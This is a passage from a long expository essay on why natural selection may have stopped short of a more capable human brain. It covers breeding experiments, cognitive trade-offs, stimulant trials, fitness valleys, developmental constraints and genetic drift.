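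The disadvantage of a long childhood depends on the death rate, though, and intelligence can lower that. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) proposed that the human way of foraging reduces deaths among both juveniles and adults compared with chimpanzees, and called their evidence for this suggestive. When children are safer, growing up slowly is less risky, and a longer childhood gives them more time to learn the skills that keep them safe. Shared child care also helps, because it lets a mother have another baby while her last child still depends on others for food. These effects would have reduced the disadvantage of each further step toward greater intelligence, so the risk of early death explains a plateau only if safety stopped improving or more learning stopped bringing benefits.

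In rich countries today, fewer than one child in a hundred dies before adulthood, so an extra year of growing up would barely reduce a child's chance of surviving to adulthood. Parents would still have to provide another year of care, and women would have less time to have children.

### Animals that breeders made smarter

Selective breeding comes closer than comparisons between species to showing what happens when only the brain changes. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the two groups. The large-brained females did better on a test in which they had to learn which number of symbols led to food. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, especially the males, and their first broods were 19 percent smaller.

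The trade-off between brain and gut that Navarrete and colleagues did not find across mammals did appear within one species of fish, the guppy. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that a single learning test was weak evidence that larger brains had made the fish more intelligent. In later work by Kotrschal's group, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones in artificial streams with a predator, but large-brained males did not. In the laboratory, where there were no predators, large-brained guppies died sooner. Whether a larger brain is an advantage therefore depends on how many predators there are and on the fish's sex.

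Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. In each generation, the flies tasted two foods, one laced with bitter quinine, and then chose where to lay their eggs after the quinine was gone. The experimenters kept the eggs of flies that still avoided the food that had been bitter. Learning improved, but Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that larvae from the improved lines did worse than control larvae when competing for scarce food. Kawecki's group also found that flies that had just formed a long-term memory died sooner without food and water, and that populations that had adapted to poor food over many generations became worse at learning.

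The fly results suggest that learning can have a disadvantage when food is short, and that plentiful food might remove it. But Maartje Liefting and colleagues bred parasitic wasps to learn faster and in 2019 reported no loss of lifespan, fat reserves, body size or fertility. After they stopped selecting for faster learning, the wasps' learning gradually returned to its original level, so faster learning probably had some small disadvantage that the other tests had missed.

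## Trade-offs within thinking itself

Food, birth and childhood limit the brain from outside. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that thinking also has trade-offs of its own, which would remain even if a brain needed no food. They were responding to enthusiasm for drugs that improve memory and attention, and disputed the assumption that more of such an ability is always better. They argued that more is often worse, because a person can overdo one ability within a single task, for example by sticking with the wrong approach for too long, and because improving one ability can weaken another.

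### How long to stick with a goal

Someone asked to name as many animals as possible might start with pets and move on to farm animals when they can't think of more pets. Moving on too late wastes time on a nearly exhausted category, but so does moving on too early, because it takes a few seconds to think of a new one. Hills and Hertwig think many everyday problems involve the same trade-off, such as when to stop gathering information and make a decision.

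Let F(t) be the payoff from spending *t* seconds on one goal, and *T* the time it takes to switch to the next. If all goals are alike, the average payoff per second is

F(t) / (t + T)

This average is highest if the person leaves when the payoff from the current goal has slowed to the average rate:

F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

In Hills and Hertwig's example, switching takes 5 seconds and F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off toward 1. The condition reduces to e^(0.6t) = 0.6t + 4, so the best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds.

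| Seconds on each goal | Payoff per second | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 96% |
| 2.9 | 0.104 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.101 | 97% |
| 6 | 0.088 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.067 | 64% |

Performance rises with persistence up to a point, then falls. Suppose a drug doubles the time people stay with a goal. A distractible person who normally moves on after 1.5 seconds would do 14 percent better, but someone already at the best time would do 14 percent worse. Anyone who normally moves on after 2 to 4 seconds is within 5 percent of the maximum, though, so a weak drug would make little difference to most people.

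### Why a gain in one ability can cost more in another

Suppose that attention to detail and alertness to one's surroundings share 100 units of some brain resource, and that each ability's score is the square root of its share. An even split gives both a score of 7.07. Moving 30 units from alertness to detail raises the score for detail by 1.87 but lowers the score for alertness by 2.60. Because each unit added to an ability helps less than the one before, any move away from the even split loses more than it gains.

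Hills and Hertwig expect this asymmetry in any trait that selection has brought to a stable optimum. Because it follows from assuming an optimum, it can't be evidence that human minds have reached one. Hills and Hertwig accept that a person who is weak in an ability may gain more than they lose by improving it.

### Mice that learn faster

In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues reported that they had improved the memory of mice by altering one gene. They targeted the NMDA receptor, a protein on neurons that opens only when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active. This helps the brain strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. Receptors containing a part called NR2B stay open longer, but animals make less NR2B as they grow up. The researchers made the mice produce extra NR2B in the forebrain.

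The altered mice were better at finding a platform hidden under water and at remembering where they had received a shock. They also lost their fear sooner once the shocks stopped. Later tests found better working memory too, and the advantage in learning lasted into old age (Lee, 2014, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*). Rats given the same change also learned better (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009, *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*).

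The drawback was that the mice reacted more strongly than other mice to inflammation, though they reacted normally to brief pain (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001, *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*). *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* (2009) suggests that this increased sensitivity could help explain why learning doesn't normally raise NR2B.

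The pain may have come from the crude method, though, rather than from better memory itself. The mice had extra NR2B in two forebrain areas that process pain, as well as in the areas that store memories. Lee suggests that changes limited to particular regions or cells might have fewer side effects. If so, an engineer could avoid the pain, but we would still have to explain why evolution did not make the same change.

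Lee lists 47 genetic changes that improve memory in mice, and several make the animals less flexible. Mice lacking the protein FKBP12 formed stronger memories of a place where they had received a shock, but were worse at learning a new escape route when the platform moved. They also preferred familiar objects to new ones. *Deletion of Glutamate Delta-1 Receptor in Mouse Leads to Enhanced Working Memory* (2013) describes mice that had better working memory but were slow to learn a new location. Unlike the FKBP12 mice, they formed weaker fear memories.

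Strong memories can still be easy to revise. The NR2B mice unlearned fear faster than normal mice, and mice that lost the gene *Cdk5* as adults got better at forming fear memories, unlearning them and finding a platform that had moved.

More than half of the changes on Lee's list involve deleting a gene. Mutations disable genes all the time, so individual wild mice have probably lost many of these genes repeatedly, yet the species has kept them. Algernon's law implies that losing them usually does some harm. But that harm could be to the liver or the immune system, and researchers have seldom checked that widely. Lee recommends running the same tests on every mouse altered in these ways, including tests of pain, anxiety, movement and social behavior.

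### Stimulants in healthy people

*Beyond attention* (2026) reports that 14 percent of people in the latest global survey had taken drugs in the past year in the hope of thinking better, up from 5 percent in 2015.

Drugs taken to enhance cognition have small benefits in healthy adults. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21, which would be about 2 and 3 points on an IQ scale. Dextroamphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate helped most with recall, by 0.43 standard deviations. An older overview by the blogger srconstantin gave a much larger figure for memory, 1.4 standard deviations.

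We would expect small average benefits if most people were already near the top of an inverted U, but also if the drugs mainly kept people awake and interested. A better test is whether the same drug helps some people and harms others. Hills and Hertwig cite a 2005 study in which modafinil helped only people with lower IQs, and a 2009 study in which amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association test but hurt high scorers. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (2025) also reports that stimulants help most when baseline performance is low.

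Some of this pattern could be a statistical artifact. People who score badly on one day, partly through bad luck, tend to do better on another day whatever they take, and people near the top of a test have little room to improve. Sorting people by their genes avoids both problems. srconstantin describes a study of tolcapone, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine. The drug improved memory in people with two copies of the gene variant that breaks dopamine down faster, and worsened it in people with two copies of the slower variant. This is good evidence for an inverted U if it replicates, but small studies of single genes often fail to.

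Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 healthy adults to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit, a puzzle in which taking the best-value items first often fails. Each person worked on eight puzzles, twice each, in four sessions, with a different treatment in each session: methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. On methylphenidate, however, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and made about six more moves, while each move improved the solution by less. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

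This looks like too much persistence, but it only partly fits Hills and Hertwig's model. On the drugs, people already made a worse first full selection of items, so they were less systematic from the start. The reversal is also hard to interpret. Luck on the placebo day could make the best performers look average on a drug, though it shouldn't make them look worse than average. But methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine tended to affect the same person in opposite directions, even though they act on the brain in similar ways, so the experiment should be repeated with more people.

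Other trials did not find harm. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 men, each of whom took a placebo and one of three drugs. Men on methylphenidate remembered about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 on the placebo. Caffeine improved sustained attention, and modafinil had no significant effect. None of the drugs worsened reasoning, creativity, working memory or any other ability tested. A trial that tests many abilities could reveal trade-offs between them, but with only 16 men on each drug, this one could easily have missed a moderate loss.

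Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam the next day. Students who took the drug before the exam averaged 40.9 points out of 72, those who took it before studying averaged 39.4, and those who took only placebos averaged 37.8. The differences were not significant, but the largest is about a third of a standard deviation, slightly more than the pooled studies would predict, and groups of about 25 are too small to distinguish such a gap from chance. The students' working memory made no difference to the result, so the study does not support an inverted U.

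Electrical stimulation has produced a clearer trade-off between two abilities. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) describes an experiment in which Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh passed a weak current through people's heads while they learned new number symbols. Stimulating one brain area helped them learn but made the new knowledge less automatic, while stimulating another had the opposite effects. It is unclear whether people face this trade-off without stimulation.

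### Memories that keep too much

Hills and Hertwig give the example of Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. Luria could find no clear limit to Shereshevskii's memory, but Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they kept changing. Most people pick out a few features of a face and ignore the rest. Shereshevskii seems to have remembered each expression in so much detail that he had trouble seeing them as the same face.

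A good memory need not prevent someone from recognizing faces, even though recognition requires ignoring some differences, because a brain could store every detail and also form a summary. Shereshevskii may have been bad at forming summaries for some reason other than his memory, and Luria studied him because he was so unusual.

Savants are weaker evidence of such trade-offs than they seem. People usually reserve the word for those who combine one spectacular skill with poor abilities elsewhere, so the definition guarantees the association. Hills and Hertwig reply that disrupting part of the brain with magnetic stimulation can bring out savant-like skills in healthy people. They also note that people with good working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are not following. Such inattention could be dangerous in a forest, but it may simply mean that they are good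 at ignoring distractions.

Their further example, which links inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews to selection for intelligence, rests on a disputed hypothesis.

### People who are good at everything

The main objection to the idea that mental abilities trade off against each other is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others. Psychologists have found this pattern for more than a century, and it is why they speak of general intelligence. People with the best memories usually reason better than average, whereas we might expect them to reason worse if memory came at the expense of reasoning.

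Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong answered a similar objection about animals in 1986. Biologists expected animals that had more young to live shorter lives, but often found that the most fertile ones lived longest. Van Noordwijk and de Jong pointed out that animals differ in how much food they get as well as in how they divide it. Similarly, money a family spends on a house can't also buy a car, yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because they are richer.

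Suppose people have an average of 100 units of mental capacity, which they divide between two abilities. The split averages 50/50, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and doesn't depend on a person's total. If the totals have a standard deviation of 20 units, the two abilities correlate at +0.59 across people. If the totals have a standard deviation of only 5 units, the correlation is −0.60. In both populations, every unit that goes to one ability is unavailable to the other.

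Abilities can correlate positively despite trade-offs between them if some people have more total capacity than others. But a trade-off in how people divide their capacity can't explain why selection didn't give everyone more of it. The explanation has to be something else, such as the energy a brain uses or the long childhood it needs.

Researchers also risk using hidden differences to defend any trade-off that nobody can find. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) cites one meta-analysis that found little sign of the expected trade-offs in animals and another that found no genetic evidence for them. Genes that helped animals survive tended to improve other traits as well. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* (2025) reports the same in wild baboons but does not rule out a subtle trade-off.

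Experiments can get around the problem by adding chicks to a nest, which makes the parents work harder without changing how good they are as parents. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined studies of birds to separate the quality of the parents from the effect of raising young on their survival, and did not find the trade-off that theory predicts.

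### What would decide the question

Comparing people with the same overall score is not enough to show a trade-off between memory and reasoning. If two people have the same average on two tests and one does better on the first, that person must do worse on the second, whether or not the two abilities trade off.

A fair test would improve one ability in randomly chosen people and measure many other abilities, chosen in advance. Repeating Repantis and colleagues' trial with several hundred people would do this for drugs. If methylphenidate improved recall but reliably worsened another ability, that would support a trade-off. If the other abilities stayed level or improved, better memory would not have to come at their expense, at least for gains of that size.

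Selective breeding could test larger changes. Researchers could breed mice for working memory alone, give them all the same food, and see whether other mental abilities declined over the generations. Researchers have already bred mice to run more, and *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* (2026) reports that these mice did not die sooner or have fewer young over their lives.

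### What more capacity would change

Extra capacity lets a mind improve at one thing without getting worse at another. In the square-root example, a brain with 120 units instead of 100 could raise its share for detail from 50 to 70 and keep 50 for alertness. Its detail score would rise from 7.07 to 8.37, while its alertness score would stay the same. It would still have to choose how to divide its units, but it could do at least as well as the smaller brain at both.

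Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, describe more general trade-offs among performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility, which apply to artificial systems as well as brains. For example, spare parts make a system of any size more robust but less efficient. A larger system has to balance the same properties, though it may still outperform a smaller one on most of them.

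The same is true of persistence, where the inverted U applies to how long a mind stays with a goal. That time is more like a setting than a capacity. If the mind in Hills and Hertwig's example could switch goals in 2.5 seconds instead of 5, its highest possible payoff per second would rise by 49 percent. The rise would be 25 percent if it still took 5 seconds to switch but worked through each goal twice as fast. Either way, it could still stay with a goal for too long, since the best time would fall to 2.2 seconds with faster switching and 1.9 seconds with faster work.

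## Why natural selection can stop short of the best design

A more capable brain may have failed to evolve because it needed too much food and parental care. But a better design may also have been possible but out of natural selection's reach. Selection spreads a change only if it raises fitness immediately. A harmful mutation tends to disappear even if one further mutation would have turned it into a great improvement.

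### How a population gets stuck

Sewall Wright expected fitness valleys to keep a species from reaching "innumerable other peaks" higher than its own, as Krug and Oros recount in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023).

Two genes are enough to create a fitness valley. Suppose one gene sets the shape of a signaling molecule in the brain, and another sets the shape of the receptor it has to fit. Each gene has a new version, and the two new versions work better together than the two old ones.

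| Signal | Receptor | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1.00 |
| New | Old | 0.99 |
| Old | New | 0.99 |
| New | New | 1.01 |

Either mutation alone lowers fitness by 1 percent, because the signal no longer fits its receptor. Selection therefore removes both mutations, although a person with both would be fitter than anyone alive.

In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) gives a real example from the malaria parasite. Four mutations in one of its enzymes can occur in 16 combinations, two of which are fitness peaks. One peak has the first and second mutations, and the other has the second and fourth. To move between them, the parasite must lose one mutation and gain another, and its fitness falls on the way.

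A mutation in a third gene can let a population get around the valley. Suppose this mutation makes the receptor accept either signal, and this helps slightly. Once the mutation has spread, the new signal does no harm, and the new receptor can follow. The third mutation can then disappear. Kaznatcheev describes a detour of this kind, so a population facing a valley between two genes isn't necessarily stuck.

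### How long it takes to cross a valley

A population can also cross a valley by luck, if the second mutation occurs in someone who already carries the first. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out how long this takes. When the first mutation is clearly harmful, the average wait in generations is about

τ = δ / (N × u₁ × u₂ × s)

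Here *N* is the number of gene copies in the population, u₁ and u₂ are the rates of the two mutations, δ is the harm the first mutation does alone, and *s* is the advantage of having both.

The effective size of the human population is commonly estimated at 10,000 people, or 20,000 gene copies. Each letter of DNA mutates about once in 100 million births. Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 1 percent, but the first alone lowers it by 0.1 percent. The first mutation then appears about once every 5,000 generations, and selection usually removes it soon afterward. Each time it appears, the chance that a descendant copy gains the second mutation and the pair then spreads is u₂s/δ, where u₂ is the second mutation's rate, s is the pair's benefit, and δ is the first mutation's harm. Here that is one in ten million, so the expected wait is 50 billion generations, or over a trillion years.

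The wait is much shorter if many different mutations would do. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

| Mutations that would work | First mutation lowers fitness by 0.1% | First mutation lowers fitness by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One for each step | 1.25 trillion years | 12.5 trillion years |
| 1,000 for the first step, 100 for the second | 12.5 million years | 125 million years |

Even the shortest of these waits is longer than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But if there were a thousand separate valleys of that kind, humans would cross one about every 12,500 years. So by this formula, our ancestors are very unlikely to have crossed any particular valley, but they may well have crossed some. Wider valleys take much longer to cross, because each additional harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/u, which is 100,000 if only one mutation would work and the harm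 is 0.1 percent.

Proteins switch genes on by attaching to short stretches of DNA. *Waiting for two mutations* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2008) estimates how long it would take for one mutation to damage such a site and another to create a new one nearby. The estimate is a few million years for fruit flies, which have enormous populations, but more than 100 million for humans. Durrett and Schmidt had earlier calculated that a single mutation could turn a near match into a working site in about 60,000 years, so human ancestors could have gained new sites fairly easily when one mutation was enough.

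Weissman's formula also assumes asexual reproduction. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, someone with one copy of each new version passes both to only a quarter of their children, so sex keeps breaking up the useful pair. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that when sex often separates the mutations and each alone is substantially harmful, the wait grows exponentially with Nδ²/s. Tripling the harm multiplies that exponent by nine. Genes close together on a chromosome usually stay together, and a little reshuffling can shorten the wait by bringing the two mutations into the same body.

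Chance differences in traits between individuals with the same genes may also help a population cross a valley faster, as *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* describes. Some carriers of the harmful first mutation do well anyway, which gives the second mutation more time to appear.

### Inherited flaws in the body

The usual example of a bad design that selection never fixed is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most muscles of the voice box. On the left side it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta and goes back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is over four meters long. In our fishlike ancestors, the corresponding nerve took a direct route to a gill, passing behind an artery. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each small lengthening did almost no harm, whereas moving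 the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required rearranging the embryo.

This example is weaker than it looks. In slightly under one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box, so development can produce the direct route, at least on that side. But this happens when the artery to the right arm takes an unusual course behind the esophagus, which occasionally makes swallowing difficult. In humans, the detour also delays a signal by only a few milliseconds, so a shorter nerve may have offered almost no advantage for selection to act on.

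The vertebrate retina seems to be built backward, because light passes through layers of neurons before it reaches the cells that detect it. The optic nerve also leaves through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has its light-detecting cells in front and no blind spot. But in our eyes, these cells sit against a layer that feeds them and recycles their worn-out parts. Kristian Franze and colleagues found in 2007 that long cells in the retina guide light through the neurons like optical fibers. At the point of sharpest vision, the neurons are pushed aside. The blind spot is a flaw, but a minor one for an animal with two eyes. It is unclear whether turning the retina around would improve human sight.

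The appendix could be a local optimum in the strict sense. It has only a limited immune function, and before surgery was available, appendicitis often killed young people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that selection could not gradually eliminate it because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. Losing it entirely would help, but each small step toward that would do harm. But this account may be wrong. Heather Smith and colleagues found that the appendix had evolved independently dozens of times in mammals and that few lineages had lost it, which suggests that it is useful. One proposal is that it shelters helpful bacteria, which can repopulate the gut after diarrhea.

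Sickle-cell disease is a clearer example, because the obstacle is inheritance itself. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. But when two people with one copy each have children, a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Selection between these two versions of the gene cannot prevent this. Casten and colleagues think something similar may have preserved language-linked genetic variation, though their evidence is weak.

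### Whether one part of the brain can grow alone

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington (1995) compared the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. They could predict the sizes of most parts of a species' brain quite accurately from the size of the whole brain. The main exception was the part that handles smell. They also found that brain regions form their neurons in much the same order across mammals, and that the regions that finish last grow most as brains get larger.

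Suppose the cells that will become one brain region double once a day for 10 days before turning into neurons, while those for another region do so for 20 days. If a mutation lengthens the whole schedule by a fifth, the first region gains two doublings and becomes 4 times as large, while the second gains four and becomes 16 times as large. The mutation enlarges every region, but it has the largest effect on those whose neurons form late, which in mammals include the cortex.

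Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any mental ability would probably enlarge the whole brain except the regions that handle smell. If so, a forager who would have benefited only from a better memory for places also had to supply energy to much other brain tissue. Each mental improvement would then have required more energy than if regions could grow separately, which could have stopped brain growth earlier.

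But Robert Barton and Paul Harvey reported in 2000 that brain regions had also changed size separately, with regions that work together tending to change together. Reinmar Hager and colleagues found in 2012 that different brain regions in mice were influenced mostly by different places in the genome. The most direct evidence comes from guppies, which Stephanie Fong and colleagues bred for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the front part of the brain. They reported in 2021 that its relative size changed within a few generations, with little change in the other regions.

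These results are fairly easy to reconcile. The brains in Finlay and Darlington's sample differed in size by a factor of about ten thousand, so a region could be twice its predicted size and still fit the overall pattern well. Linked growth probably made it harder for selection to improve one ability at a time, but given the guppy results, it is hard to argue that this was impossible.

### What a redesign would break

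Other features of the brain have changed much less than its size. Insects and mammals both use the chemicals glutamate and GABA to carry signals between neurons, and almost all mammals have a cortex with roughly six layers. These features may have persisted because they are close to the best available, or because so much depends on them that almost any change does harm.

Signaling chemistry is hard to change because the same molecules work in many places. The mice with extra NR2B learned faster, but the altered receptors were also in areas that process pain. Gene duplication has sometimes avoided this problem, because the copies can specialize. Humans have nine genes for the main part of the sodium channels that produce electrical pulses, and different ones predominate in the brain, the heart and the muscles. A mutation in the heart's version can therefore leave the brain unaffected. But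 specialization doesn't make changes to the brain's own versions safe, since many mutations in one of them cause severe epilepsy in childhood.

The layers of the cortex form in the embryo as neurons migrate outward from deep in the brain, with later ones passing those already in place. In mice with a defect in the gene for a protein called reelin, the layers end up in roughly the reverse order. These mice stagger and shake, and people with similar mutations have serious disabilities. But much of the harm to the mice comes from the cerebellum, which reelin also affects, and their disordered cortex still contains fairly normal maps of touch and vision. The order of the layers may therefore matter less than the many other processes that a mutation disrupts when it changes that order.

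Birds provide evidence that another arrangement can work. They have no six-layered cortex like ours, but crows and parrots match apes on some tests of reasoning. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain, on average, about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A bird's design may not still be better at the size of a human brain, but even if it were, no mammal could switch to it through small changes that each helped.

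### Local optimum, constraint and missing material

Some obstacles that keep a better brain from evolving would be harder for an engineer to overcome than others. At a local optimum, mutants partway to the better design appear but have fewer children. Making all the changes together, as Yudkowsky suggests, would get around this. Under a developmental constraint, the useful intermediate never appears, because embryos don't develop in a way that produces it. The engineer would have to change how the embryo develops, which is much harder than editing a few genes.

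Some better designs are beyond evolution's reach because they need materials that living things can't make. Bostrom and colleagues cite diamond tooth enamel and a titanium skeleton. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but living things have no way to join them into solid metal. A proposed artificial red blood cell would let people hold their breath for 3.8 hours, but it relies on materials and pressures that evolution could not have used. In such cases, an engineer needs only access to something that cells can't make, not a better understanding of biology than evolved designs reflect.

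For most features of the brain, nobody knows which obstacle applies. Kaznatcheev makes a similar point about leftovers such as goose bumps and wisdom teeth. Removing them might save energy, but we don't know whether a small mutation could do it or whether evolution would have to pass through worse designs first.

### Landscapes too hard to climb

A population can also fall short without getting stuck, because the climb takes too long. If each mutation helps or harms in the same way whatever other genes are present, the landscape is smooth, and a population that differs from the best design at *n* genes reaches it in *n* steps. Kaznatcheev showed that interactions between genes can make the climb much longer, even when there is only one peak and none of the two-gene traps described above. On some of these landscapes, there is a short route to the peak from every starting point, but a population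 that takes whichever helpful mutation comes next will usually follow a much longer one.

The expected length of that route grows roughly as e raised to the cube root of *n*. For 20,000 genes, that would be about 600 billion steps, ignoring constants.

*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, *Genetics*, 2019) calls such landscapes "hard." When two-gene traps are also allowed, there are landscapes on which no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in a feasible time, even with sex, drift or large mutations. This can happen when each gene's contribution to fitness depends on only two other genes. This stronger result assumes that a certain class of search problems has no fast general solution, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

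Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built an even simpler network of interacting genes, which can be covered from one end to the other by overlapping groups of no more than four. From one starting point, every uphill route is exponentially long, so choosing better steps would not help. An engineer who knew all the interactions could still use a computer to find the best design in reasonable time, because the engineer would not have to climb one step at a time as selection does. Nobody has anything close to that knowledge of the brain.

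These proofs show that hard landscapes are mathematically possible, but not that genes form them. When Kaznatcheev surveyed experiments in 2013, most complete measurements covered only four or five mutations, far too few to tell whether real landscapes are hard. Long experiments with bacteria provide some indirect evidence. On a hard landscape, the advantage of the next helpful mutation must shrink slowly, and the bacteria's fitness kept rising in a way consistent with this. But other models predict a similar slow rise.

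Hard landscapes would also be an odd explanation for a plateau. A population on a hard landscape still has helpful mutations available, so its fitness should keep rising. Brain size could stay level while other traits improved, but that would leave unexplained why further improvement no longer involved larger brains. Computational difficulty better explains why humans don't have the best possible brain than why brain growth stopped.

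### How much thousands of dimensions help

Ronald Fisher doubted Wright's picture from the beginning. A point is a peak only if every direction from it leads down, and with thousands of directions, it seems likely that at least one leads up. In a 1931 letter, Fisher speculated that true peaks would be very rare, because most places where a landscape levels off would be saddles, like mountain passes.

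Even if peaks are a tiny proportion of all combinations of genes, there can still be a huge number of them. Suppose 1,000 genes come in two versions each, and the fitness of every combination is random. A combination is a peak if it is fitter than all 1,000 combinations that differ from it by one gene. About one combination in 1,001 is a peak, but there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations, so there are about 10²⁹⁸ peaks. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* cites similar mathematical results for other complex landscapes, which have many peaks and even more saddles, and concludes that a population would probably end up on a peak that isn't the highest.

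Sergey Gavrilets developed a different version of Fisher's argument in the 1990s. He divided genetic combinations into those that work about equally well and those that don't. If each combination has 10,000 neighbors and only one in a thousand works, a working combination still has about ten working neighbors. The working combinations then form a network of ridges across the whole landscape, and a population can drift along it without crossing a valley. Such networks are plausible for real molecules. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* notes that landscapes can contain large neutral regions and that studies of short RNA sequences found few peaks.

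But selection gives a population no direction along a level ridge, so the population may wander for a very long time before it comes near a better design. Uphill routes are harder to find. Krug and Oros give a formula for when such a route exists in a random landscape. If a population differs from the best combination at half of a very large number of genes, the formula implies that there is almost certainly no uphill route to that combination, even with detours, unless the population starts among the worst 28 percent of all combinations.

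Real landscapes are not random, and they vary a lot. Krug and Oros cite a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original COVID-19 virus from that of the first Omicron variant. The mutations could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion orders, but no order makes the protein bind more strongly at every step. The virus still evolved all 15, perhaps because some helped it in other ways. Another study, of nine positions in a bacterial gene, found a landscape with many peaks that was still easy to climb. In some models where adapting to one extreme of the environment reduces fitness at the other, a huge number of uphill routes lead to every peak. The number of peaks therefore doesn't determine how far a population can climb.

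For brain size and test performance, an additive model, in which each genetic variant adds or subtracts a fixed amount, may be close to the truth. In *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, Kinney describes additive landscapes as the simplest and most widely used kind. Polygenic scores also assume that effects are additive, and they work reasonably well. The ancient DNA from West Eurasia suggests that selection still had plenty of useful variants to act on, and a population with such variants can become somewhat smarter without crossing a valley.

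Fitness valleys are therefore a poor explanation for why our ancestors' brains stopped growing, unless larger brains ran into some problem that only a new design could solve, which is quite possible. Selection could easily have made the existing kind of brain bigger, but a bigger one would have needed more food, caused more birth complications and required a longer childhood. A design with more tightly packed neurons or signals that used less energy might have reduced these burdens, but evolving it could have required several mutations that are harmful on their own.

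## Small populations and weak selection on many genes

Natural selection may fail to improve the brain even when each genetic change along the way would help. If only a few people carry a useful variant, it can vanish because they happen to die young or have no children, and a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance. Both outcomes are more common when the population is small and the variant has little effect.

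### When chance outweighs selection

In a population of 10,000 people, genetic drift typically changes the frequency of a variant at 50 percent by about 0.35 percentage points per generation. If each copy of the variant raises fitness by 0.1 percent, selection changes its frequency by only 0.025 points. But selection acts in the same direction every generation, whereas the changes from drift largely cancel out.

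Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a single new copy of a variant will eventually replace all the others:

u = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here *s* is the fitness advantage each copy gives, and *N* is the number of people who reproduce. When *Ns* is large, the chance that a new mutation spreads to the whole population is about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 1 percent advantage disappears 98 times in 100, usually while it is still rare. As *s* approaches zero, the chance approaches 1/(2*N*), because each of the 2*N* copies of the gene is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over. When *s* is well below 1/(2*N*), a helpful variant is hardly more likely to spread than a harmful one.

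### How small the ancestral population was

The *N* in Kimura's formula should be the effective population size, *Ne*, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift as the real one. *Ne* is usually well below the number of people alive, partly because some people have far more children than others and partly because drift is much stronger in generations when the population is small. A population that spends half its generations at 100,000 and half at 5,000 drifts about as much as one that stays at 9,500.

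Geneticists estimate *Ne* for our ancestors from living people's DNA. In a small population, any two copies of a gene tend to have a recent common ancestor. According to *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, 60 copies of a gene would have a 98 percent chance of sharing an ancestor within the past two million years if *Ne* had always been 10,000, but only a 0.4 percent chance if it had been 100,000. In the real data, the common ancestor was more than two million years old at 19 percent of the genome locations examined. A drop in *Ne* from 100,000 to 10,000 about a million years ago fit the data best.

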